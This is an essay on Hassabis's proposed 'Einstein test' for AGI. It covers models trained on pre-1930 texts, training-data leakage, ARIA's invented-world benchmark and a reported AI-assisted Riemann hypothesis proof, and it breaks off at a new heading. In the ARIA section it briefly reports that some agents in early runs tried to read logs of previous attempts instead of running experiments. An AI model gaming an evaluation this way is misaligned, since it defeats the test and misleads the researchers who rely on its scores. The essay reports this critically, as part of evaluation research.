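A theory's axioms can't be deduced from the theory, but they may follow from other things that people already believe. Zahavy lists seven requirements that Einstein set for his theory. One is that the energy of a gravitational field must produce gravity. Zahavy says Einstein deduced this from E = mc² and the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. Another is that the theory must agree with Newton's when gravity is weak, which any successor had to do. Einstein's reason for seeking a new theory was also partly logical, because Newton's gravity acts directly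 across a distance while electromagnetism works through fields. Zahavy thinks an AI could notice this conflict, but says that finding a fault is different from repairing it. He's right, although every assumption that Einstein could deduce made his jump to the theory smaller.

The claim that there were almost no errors to correct depends on how one measures them. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) puts the unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit at about 43 arcseconds per century. Mercury circles the Sun about 415 times in a century, so this is about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, or less than a ten-millionth of a full circle. A program that minimised its average error over all known observations would have gained almost nothing by correcting it. Astronomers took it seriously because it was larger than the uncertainty in their measurements, and they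 searched unsuccessfully for decades for Vulcan, a planet that would explain it. The error gave little indication of what to change. Adding a planet was a much smaller step than giving up ordinary geometry, and it had already explained the irregularities in Uranus's orbit.

Shalyt and colleagues agree with Zahavy that Einstein didn't build general relativity from data about Mercury. But Mercury mattered more than Zahavy allows when he says it "was not considered important enough". In December 1907, Einstein wrote to Conrad Habicht that he hoped a new theory of gravity would explain Mercury's orbit, and in 1915 the orbit helped him reject one theory and trust another. Science 2.0 calls his result a postdiction, because astronomers already knew the figure, but an impressive one, because he adjusted nothing to fit it. The theory also predicted how much the Sun would bend starlight, which astronomers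 tested during the 1919 eclipse. An AI taking the Einstein test could use Mercury as Einstein did, to check a theory it had reached by other means.

Data can also suggest a new theory without contradicting the old one. Einstein imagined a falling observer, which gave a "deep physical meaning" to the known fact that all bodies fall alike. A system that looked for the simplest set of assumptions might also have tried to explain why inertial and gravitational mass are equal. Zahavy replies that general relativity is simple only in hindsight, and that a program looking for simplicity would have chosen the hypothetical planet Vulcan over years of more complicated mathematics. That is a good reason to expect the search to be hard, but a temporary loss of simplicity need not stop a program, since chess programs often sacrifice a piece for a later advantage.

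Moreover, language models learn physics from text, not by reducing their errors about planets, and can then reason about a question without further training. The texts available in 1907 included the physicist Ernst Mach's criticisms of Newton, which influenced Einstein, and a model could pursue those criticisms even if every prediction were perfect. The premise also fails for special relativity, as Zahavy's own history shows. In the late 19th century, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and physicists struggled to explain why.

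### Whether discovery needs a body

Einstein said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, which supports the idea that he thought in physical images. But he had never floated inside a falling box. He could work out what would happen in one because he knew that all bodies fall with the same acceleration. If a person and their keys both accelerate at g, the acceleration of one relative to the other is g − g = 0. A language model can do that subtraction. The harder step was to treat the result as a clue to the nature of gravity, which generations of physicists had not done despite their bodily experience.

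A body is therefore not sufficient, and may not be necessary. Shalyt and colleagues say that the Dirac equation and the Higgs mechanism, two later advances in physics, began with abstract principles, and it is hard to say what physical sensation would correspond to either. Zahavy himself mentions Kepler's Neoplatonic belief that the Sun must be central. A machine might hold a strong conviction like this about how the world should be arranged without having a body.

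Hassabis is closer to Zahavy on this question. He told Albergotti that AI must understand "the world of atoms, not just the world of bits", and that "imagination is a type of simulation". Zahavy hopes world models will help. These are AI systems that generate an environment and let a user act in it, such as Google DeepMind's Genie. With a good enough one, an AI could cut the cable of a simulated lift and watch what happened, which might lead it to the equivalence principle. But a simulator trained on videos of everyday life will show everyday physics, where nobody can see gravity bending light or slowing clocks. The AI would have to reason its way to those effects, as Einstein did.

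Zahavy makes a good case that fitting the available data more closely would not have led to general relativity, but he has not shown that language models are structurally incapable of finding it.

### Good students and questioners

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks the missing ability is a willingness to question what one has learned. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he writes that he got top marks throughout school because he could predict what the examiners wanted. As a doctoral student, he found that he was a mediocre researcher who couldn't invent much that wasn't already in a book. He thinks AI companies are building the same kind of student. In his view, breakthroughs come from people who ask whether everyone else is mistaken, as Copernicus did about the Earth and the Sun, so people are wrong to imagine Einstein as a very good student scaled up.

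Wolf's reply to *Machines of Loving Grace* uses Amodei's example of CRISPR to make a different point. Amodei takes the 25-year delay in repurposing CRISPR as a sign that more talented researchers would speed up biology. Wolf attributes the delay to nobody having asked whether a known bacterial mechanism might have an entirely different use. The delay is consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't support one over the other.

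Some people cite "move 37", a surprising move that AlphaGo made against a champion in 2016, as evidence that AI already has Einstein's kind of originality. Wolf considers the move an excellent answer to a question set by the rules of Go. Fortune (2025) reports that he, like Hassabis, thinks inventing the game is harder than mastering it and compares inventing the game to asking original questions in science.

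Wolf's evidence is mostly his own career and some anecdotes about geniuses who did badly at school. Einstein did fail his first entrance exam for the university in Zurich, but he was only 16 and did very well in mathematics and physics. Wolf's claim that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is out of date. Shalyt and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős using techniques from two different fields. This doesn't contradict Wolf's main point, because it was Erdős who had asked the question.

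Wolf suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that is not in its training data, to see whether it starts producing the right questions. This is much like the Einstein test, except that a model could get credit for a good question even if it never found the answer.

Shalyt and colleagues offer two reasons why models might ask poor questions. First, developers train them to predict likely text and to give answers that people approve of, which favours the consensus, whereas revolutionary work looks wrong to most experts at first. Second, scientists rarely write down how they choose problems, so models have little to learn from. Both explanations are plausible. However, a model trained only to disagree would produce a lot of nonsense, because most ideas that look wrong to experts are wrong. It would also need a way to discard its bad ideas.

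### Physics in reverse

Shalyt and colleagues also claim that AI's best-known contributions to physics have reversed the order in which the subject developed. People first predicted patterns without mathematical laws, as Mayan astronomers did. Later they found equations that fitted the data, such as Kepler's laws, and then principles that explained the equations, as Newton and Einstein did. AI instead started with programs such as BACON and Eureqa, which extracted equations from data. More recent successes, such as AlphaFold for proteins and GraphCast for weather, predict very accurately but give no explicit laws.

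They attribute the trend to developers, who mostly choose to reward accurate prediction. They also admit that the history is approximate, since Kepler thought he was explaining the heavens, not merely fitting a curve to data. The idea of a reversal fits only two of the three stages, because AI didn't start with principles and work back from them. Their examples also include recent language models that found formulas in particle physics, which is a move back towards equations.

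Their classification of discoveries is more useful. Category A covers new solutions and predictions, category B covers new equations and laws, and category C covers new principles or mathematical frameworks, including general relativity. As of July 2026, they knew of no AI discovery in category C. Hassabis's test requires one, so an AI could make many valuable discoveries in categories A and B and still fail it.

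### Quantum gravity as a future test

Sam Altman has suggested a similar test using an unsolved problem, quantum gravity. Physicists have no accepted theory that combines general relativity, which describes gravity, with quantum theory, which describes matter on the smallest scales. TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you* recounts a video call on 24 September 2025 between Altman, who was at the publisher Axel Springer in Berlin, and David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing. Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, the model would also be able to describe "the problems it was thinking about and why it decided to work on that". Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

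Deutsch cares about the explanation because he thinks people show general intelligence through their own history of choosing what matters to them. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts*, he says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" and that science begins with seeing a problem. But a language model could invent a convincing story afterwards, so a full record of its work would be better evidence. Altman has also already named quantum gravity as the problem, so if OpenAI set GPT-8 to work on it to pass the test, people would have made the choice that was supposed to be the model's. The Einstein test has the same weakness if the examiners ask for a new theory of gravity, because nobody had asked Einstein for one in 1907.

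The answer to an unsolved problem can't already be in the training data, but the examiners don't know it either. Science 2.0 points out that physicists have candidate theories, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but lack the experimental evidence to choose between them. An AI's theory might remain untested for decades.

On 25 November 2026, a Stanford physicist published a paper that claims to quantise gravity and credits GPT-6 Astra in its acknowledgements. Altman and Brockman both shared it. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim, in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), writes that it "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity". He objects that its method turns the quantities in general relativity into quantum ones with no guarantee that the result will agree with general relativity where it should. Even if the paper were right, it might not satisfy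 Deutsch. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists it among that month's AI results and observes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

### One discovery and general ability

A narrow system might pass either test, just as it might make a prize-worthy discovery, and Windows Central raises this objection to Altman's test. We can safely assume that a person who discovers general relativity could also learn to cook or follow the plot of a film, because we know a lot about what else people can do, but we can't safely assume the same of a machine. Hassabis complains that AI systems win gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad and then fail at simple maths problems, which he says shouldn't happen in a true general intelligence. A system could pass his test and still have this fault, so passing is not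 sufficient for AGI even by his own definition.

A single success could also be luck. If a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the right theory on each independent attempt, it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Examiners who know the answer could then pick out the correct theory from hundreds of wrong ones, but nobody in 1911 could have done that. The system should therefore have to choose and defend its best theory before the examiners look at any of them.

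Luck may play a part in human discoveries too. Gunnar Nordström, a Finnish physicist, developed a rival to Einstein's theory of gravity at about the same time. Nordström's theory implied that the Sun does not bend starlight, and the eclipse observations counted against it. Einstein was probably not just lucky, because he had already discovered special relativity.

Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing an AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws for it to discover. Examiners could create many such worlds and measure how often the AI succeeds. But the examiners would have thought of all the laws, so success would be weaker evidence that the AI could find an idea nobody has had.

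## Training a model on old texts to see whether it finds relativity

The Einstein test requires an AI system with no prior knowledge of relativity, but the training data of every commercial language model includes many explanations of it. Asking such a model to ignore them doesn't help, because nobody could tell whether it had discovered relativity or recalled it. Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on old books and newspapers. Other researchers have instead tested modern models on disguised physics or on invented worlds whose laws appear in no textbook.

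### A protocol for the test

In May 2026, a group of researchers published a protocol for testing whether an AI system can reproduce a past breakthrough. The developers first submit the system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts then chooses a breakthrough that the system has not seen and assembles everything people knew beforehand. The system may train on this collection and consult it during the test, but the testers must make sure that no other knowledge reaches the system. If the system learns partly from a simulated world, the committee must also supply the simulation.

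The testers then tell the system which problems scientists were facing at the time. They have to word this carefully, because an innocent-looking hint may reveal which facts turned out to matter. The protocol's own example, for special relativity, would give away part of the answer. It suggests asking the system to explain the behaviour of light or time dilation, which is the slowing of moving clocks. Time dilation is a consequence of Einstein's theory, and nobody observed it until 1938.

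During the test, a team of experts acts as the system's research assistant. The team supplies the result of any experiment the system asks for, provided that people could have done it at the time. If they couldn't, the system may suggest another approach, which the team has to carry out. Scientists do experiments, so this is fair in principle, but it could give the system more help than Einstein had. In 1911, he calculated how much the Sun's gravity should bend starlight and got about half the right value. Astronomers had the equipment to check, but rain and then the war ruined the early expeditions, and they had no result until 1919. A system that asked for the measurement would learn at once that the 1911 theory was wrong, whereas Einstein finished general relativity without that result.

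A run ends when the system gives up or announces a solution, even a wrong one, so it can't submit hundreds of theories. To pass, the system needs a solution "formally equivalent" to the historical discovery, or a better one.

That standard is too loose for special relativity. In 1904, the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz published equations for lengths and times in a moving system that were almost the same as those Einstein published the following year. Lorentz kept the ether and treated the altered time as a mathematical device, whereas Einstein dropped the ether and concluded that time itself differs from one observer to another. Examiners who compared only the equations might pass a system that had copied Lorentz, so they would have to compare the assumptions as well.

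The protocol does not yet specify some important details, including the time limit, the budget and the number of breakthroughs a system must rediscover. No attempt so far has followed it in full.

### What was left to find

In Hassabis's best-known version of the test, the training data may include nothing written after a knowledge cutoff of 1911. He has also proposed a cutoff of 1901, with special relativity as the target, according to 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site.

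| Cutoff | In print by then | Left to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1901 | Newton's mechanics and law of gravity; Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism; Michelson and Morley's failure to detect the ether; the unexplained part of Mercury's orbit; the mathematics of curved spaces | Special relativity and general relativity |
| Early 1905 | All of the above; Lorentz's equations of 1904; Henri Poincaré's statement of a principle of relativity | Doing without the ether and absolute time; general relativity |
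| 1911 | All of the above; special relativity and E = mc²; Hermann Minkowski's four-dimensional spacetime; Einstein's equivalence principle and his first calculation of how gravity bends light | Gravity as the curvature of spacetime; the final equations; the explanation of Mercury's orbit; the correct bending of light |

With the 1901 cutoff, the system would face a contradiction. In Newton's mechanics speeds add up, so a ball thrown forwards from a moving train travels faster than the train, but Maxwell's equations give light one fixed speed. The Chinese commentary argues that an AI could notice the conflict but would try to settle it within the old framework, because its idea of what is reasonable comes from old texts. The commentary concludes flatly that the AI would fail, but it offers no experiment, and the old texts contained more disagreement than it allows for. Poincaré had questioned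 absolute time in print since 1898, so a model could have picked up the doubt from his work.

The 1911 cutoff makes the test of originality much easier, because Einstein had already published the equivalence principle by then. A system would still have to connect gravity with curved spacetime and find the right equations, which took Einstein four more years, but it would not have to come up with the thought experiment of the falling observer. Even Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly work out the rest from Einstein's assumptions. A 1906 cutoff would test originality better, because it falls after special relativity but before that thought experiment.

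### Three historical models

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and special and general relativity. He described physical observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the lift thought experiment, a version of Einstein's argument for the equivalence principle. *AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a *Nature* report on the work.

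The model mostly failed. It produced plausible-sounding physics by imitating its sources, with little sign that it understood how the phenomena were related. Its best answer was that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta that Einstein proposed in 1905. This is weak evidence of discovery, because Newton had described light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier and the model may have been repeating his idea. The model also didn't develop the idea further, whereas Einstein used light quanta to predict how the energy of electrons ejected from a metal depends on the colour of the light.

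In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a larger model with a cutoff of 31 December 1930. They mention Hassabis's question about general relativity, but their model can't be used to answer it because both theories of relativity were well known by 1930. They suggest testing the model on later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computing machine Alan Turing described in 1936.

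Their own tests were more modest. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Descriptions of events after the cutoff were more surprising, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s. They also gave the model a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved a few, but every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, given a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This took some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, but it is still very far from inventing a theory.

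In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913. Its cutoff would suit a test on general relativity, but they instead tested its language, its knowledge of historical events and its answers to school science questions. So of the three models, only Hla's has been given the problem for which Hassabis designed the test.

Luo and colleagues also gave the same multiple-choice exams to all three models and, for comparison, to a small modern model. The parameters in the table are the numbers a model learns in training. Most questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

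| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Easier school science | Harder school science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model (listed as GPT-1900) | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder questions, though it was tested before any training to follow instructions. Even so, it would be very surprising if a model at this level had found general relativity.

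### Too little text

The historical models are weak partly because so little old text exists in digital form. Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and had to go through them more than twice in training. Levine and colleagues used 260 billion and estimate that they could collect well over a trillion, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text because it excludes two more decades of publishing.

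Another problem is that software has to transcribe the texts from scanned pages, and it garbles many of them. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software makes fewer mistakes, but it is an AI trained on modern text and sometimes inserts modern facts.

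Physics makes up very little of the remaining text, which probably includes more sermons than papers on electrodynamics. Books make up more than 99% of the text used for TypewriterLM, and papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13%. The books include science, but all the text is in English, while Einstein published in German and Poincaré mostly in French.

Some of the apparent weakness of models trained on old texts comes from the exams. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in the style and setting of an earlier century, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, and talkie-1930 scored 52.3% on the rewritten test. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, using the same design and amount of computing. The twin did better on average, but removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

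*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from English-language texts of 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text scored best when the researchers measured the probability each model gave to the right answers, but they couldn't compete with commercial models at writing answers freely. A system taking the Einstein test has to write its own theory, which requires the ability these models lack.

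### How later knowledge gets in

A weak model may fail although a better one would have succeeded. Leakage, in which later knowledge reaches a model that is supposed to lack it, causes the opposite error, because the model may succeed by repeating that knowledge.

Leakage often comes from misdated texts. A library may list a modern edition of a Victorian book, with a new introduction, under the book's original year. Levine and colleagues say that models like theirs are "contamination-free by construction", but they report that an earlier version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. They had filtered the collection for anachronisms, but the filter missed some.

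Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Library records sometimes date a journal by the year of its first volume, so later volumes of any journal that began before 1913 could pass the filter. This is especially worrying for the Einstein test because physicists publish in long-running journals.

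Luo and colleagues measured little leakage when they asked each model about more than 1,000 events after its cutoff. TypewriterLM gave the right year and correct details for about one of them. Under a looser rule that ignored the year, talkie recognised about nine. But even talkie gave full answers for only 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM for 6.2%, so a failure to recall a later event is poor evidence that the model never read about it. Low average leakage also does not rule out a leak about relativity, and a single popular book on the subject could spoil the test.

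Modern knowledge can also enter after the main training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions, usually with example conversations written by people today or by modern AI models. Levine and colleagues started instead with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. They then had one version of Anthropic's model Claude grade talkie's answers and another hold conversations with it. After this process, one early version of talkie wrote in numbered lists like those on a modern website. A grader that consistently gives higher scores to answers that agree with modern physics can push the model towards such answers, even if it never mentions relativity.

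Luo and colleagues were stricter. Claude wrote some of their questions, but the answers could contain only words from a passage written before 1913, plus common words such as "the" and "this". This restriction made leakage through the answers much less likely. It also made the training narrower, and TypewriterLM lost slightly more often than it won in direct comparisons with Hla's model, whose training used answers that modern AI models had written freely.

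Finally, the examiner's prompt can give the model later knowledge that the old texts don't contain. Hla's lift thought experiment is a good example, because choosing to think about a closed lift was one of Einstein's great steps.

### Disguising the discovery

Researchers can give a modern model a disguised version of a past discovery instead of training a weak model on old text. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical vocabulary of their fields, so that a model has to work out the solution itself.

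An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a model on disguised and undisguised versions of the same theories. The model had to choose which of two theories was a reinterpretation, meaning that it made the same predictions as the other with fewer assumptions. One pair was relativity and Lorentz's ether theory. Two other pairs came from the history of science, and the researchers invented the remaining two. They presented each pair 12 times in three forms: with the real names, with the names changed, and with the names changed and the statistics on how well each theory fitted the data removed.

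| Pair of theories | Real names | Names changed | Names changed, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dark energy or grey dust between galaxies | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented pairs | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model did very well when given the real names, but without them it did no better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The researchers conclude that on these five cases it behaved as if it were recalling the answer rather than judging the theories.

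Relativity was the exception because the model could recognise its algebra. The equations contain the expression

1/√(1 − v²)

where v is the speed of a moving object as a fraction of the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, the expression equals 1.25, so a moving clock takes 1.25 seconds to tick off one second. Calling v something else does not hide the formula. The discovery that Hassabis chose is therefore among the hardest to disguise. Without relativity, the model was right in only 17 of 48 trials after the names had changed, somewhat worse than guessing.

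The invented pairs complicate the conclusion about memory. The model can't have remembered the history of theories the researchers made up, but its accuracy on them still fell from 83% to 25%. Meaningful names probably helped it understand the question, and the paper notes that changing names also affects how well models do school arithmetic.

The experiment also used only one model, an openly available OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters that is much less capable than the leading systems of 2026, and the paper makes no claim beyond its five cases. Choosing between two finished theories is also much easier than inventing one. The result is a good reason to distrust a modern model's success on a famous discovery, but it is weak evidence of what a stronger model could do.

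### Worlds with invented laws

The Albert Benchmark from ARIA, a British agency that funds research, uses unpublished laws so that models cannot answer from memory. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect, each with about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. ARIA is keeping the details secret so that they don't end up in the training data of future models.

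An AI agent called Albert investigates each world with three to six simulated instruments. It runs the same language model in several roles. One explores the world, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third chooses which to test, and a fourth carries out the experiment. The cycle repeats until Albert decides that it has a complete theory or 24 hours have passed. ARIA runs each model three times in each world and counts the rules found in the best run.

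In June 2026, GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. In the world of cause and effect, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics. These scores are good evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat rules they have read. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may score higher.

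The scoring is generous because it counts only the best of three runs and does not penalize wrong rules, so an agent could gain by proposing many. AI models judge the answers, although people have checked many of them. ARIA also raises the concern that if AI models help design the worlds, the rules may be easy for such models to guess.

Leakage is possible even in invented worlds. In early runs, some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing experiments. Reading the logs would defeat a test of whether an agent can find the rules itself, so ARIA then isolated the runs from one another.

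Albert also has to state the rules, which is harder than making accurate predictions. 张 describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits but produced a different, faulty law for each system. A test of its predictions alone could have missed these errors.

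However, the benchmark does not test whether Albert can choose a problem, because Albert is told from the start that the world has hidden laws and that its job is to find them.

### What a pass or a failure would show

Hla's failed experiment is almost no evidence about whether AI can make discoveries like Einstein's. To learn more from a failure, researchers would need to show that the model could do the physics of its own time, for example by giving it university exam questions from before the cutoff. They could also train an otherwise identical model on modern text, as Levine and colleagues did. If the modern model had read about relativity and still couldn't explain it, the old model's failure would probably be due to its small size. If the old model could solve hard problems in the physics of 1906 but never questioned Newton's gravity, that would be evidence for Zahavy's view.

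What a pass would show depends on the cutoff date of the texts and how much help the model gets. With a 1911 cutoff, it would show that a machine could finish general relativity after Einstein had published the central idea. That would be a remarkable achievement in mathematics and physics, but not the whole of his discovery. If the cutoff were 1906, and nobody mentioned falling lifts to the model or asked it for a new theory of gravity, a pass would refute the claim that language models are structurally incapable of Einstein's conceptual leap.

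After either result, the researchers would need to search the training text for later physics, because a sudden success is far more likely to come from leakage than from genius. They should also repeat the test on discoveries less famous than relativity, which would be easier to keep out of the training data and harder for an examiner to hint at by accident.

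## The mathematics and science of 2026 as test cases

Tests on unsolved problems can use the strongest current models, because they don't require models trained only on old texts. The most important case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude, and specialists certified it the next day. What the proof implies about AI depends on which parts of the work Alpöge did and which Claude did.

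### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but they turn up at irregular intervals. In 1896, mathematicians proved a formula that estimates how many primes lie below any given number. The true count wanders above and below the estimate, and Bernhard Riemann had already linked the size of this error to a function now called the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

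Here s is a complex number, which has two parts and can represent a point on a plane. The sum makes sense only when the first part of s, called the real part, is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to the rest of the plane. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that the real part of s is ½ at all the remaining zeros.

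Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes stays as close to the estimate as possible. In 1976, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, under the hypothesis, the error in the estimated number of primes below x is less than √x·ln(x)/(8π) once x is larger than a few thousand. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the error there would be at most about 1.1 million.

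Mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis. In 2021, Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian reported that computers had confirmed it for trillions of zeros, though no finite number of examples can prove a claim about infinitely many. The proof surprised people by arriving so soon. According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected one in 2035. Five weeks before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050".

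### What the computers checked

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments so precisely that a computer can check them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel accepts each step of a proof only if it follows logically from the axioms and earlier steps. If Claude makes a plausible mistake, the kernel should reject it.

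A successful proof check establishes only the exact statement in the file. Someone could name a theorem "Riemann hypothesis" and prove something much easier under that name. They could also add an unproved assumption or exploit a bug in the checker.

The Lean and Mathlib communities looked for all of these problems. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that same statement, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). On 21 November, the communities jointly certified both the statement and the proof, expressing "full confidence" in the result. The two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib endorsed the certification. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that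 the communities used several separately written checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. They ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his own checks, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that someone rebuilt the proof on an isolated machine and got an identical file of more than 61.5 billion bytes. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

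The proof is therefore very unlikely to be wrong. It also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader versions mathematicians have proposed.

### What Alpöge and Claude each did

Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits how many points of a certain kind there can be by constructing a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at each of them. For example, (x − 3)⁵ has a zero of multiplicity 5 at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros counted with multiplicity, so if it has a zero of multiplicity at least 5 at every point, there can be at most 20 points.

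Mathematicians can show that a polynomial's zero has high multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial repeatedly and checking that the derivatives are also zero at that point. This method doesn't carry over to whole numbers, because a number such as 7 can't be differentiated in any ordinary sense. The new proof replaces repeated differentiation with a chain of theta lifts, which are transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with this substitute. His own wording leaves the credit less clear, because he writes that ideas from a simplified problem "led us" to it.

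Alpöge says that Claude suggested the length of the chain, which is √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million. He expects this to astonish other mathematicians and says it was one of tens of such contributions. He claims credit for deciding to combine two ideas from the simplified problem and for finding the right setting to apply them in. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them, which relies on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

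This account comes from Claude's human collaborator, who works for the company that sells Claude. Giving Claude so much credit leaves less for him, but it serves the interests of his employer, which had listed its shares on the stock market that week. His admission that he doesn't understand parts of the proof is more convincing than his praise of Claude, since it would be an odd thing to invent.

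Anthropic had previously asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a lesser result about the zeros, which Alpöge and a colleague then examined. Alpöge's guidance may explain why Claude succeeded the second time, but he used an unreleased version, so the model may have improved as well. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing the newer model on the same problem, first without Alpöge's ideas and then with other number theorists guiding it, while keeping the published proof from the model.

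Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a step involving Stepanov's method, and thezvi attributes that step to an announcement by OpenAI. If that is right, part of the starting material came from a competitor's AI.

### A proof that nobody fully understands

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, calls the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but says that no human understands it yet. James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal, is "super excited" by the solution but finds its AI origin "slightly unsatisfying", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein has written a draft guide to the argument, and Alpöge intends to write it up properly. As of December 2026, no journal had published a complete, human-readable account. Early news reports mentioned a draft of more than 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later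 apologised for a joke about that figure.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, has not decided whether to pay him. On 22 November its website still described the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and won general acceptance among mathematicians. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* relays a BBC report that the institute will consider the award after formal verification. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" and said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". ERR Novaator's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* points out that the rules allow several people to share a prize but don't mention AI.

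A second proof may eventually show how much the result depended on Claude. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft of more than 900 pages without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it, and he says it has many problems. If he can repair them, people could have proved the hypothesis without Claude at about the same time, although Masullo had worked on it for far longer than six weeks.

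### Navier–Stokes and the 10,000 agents

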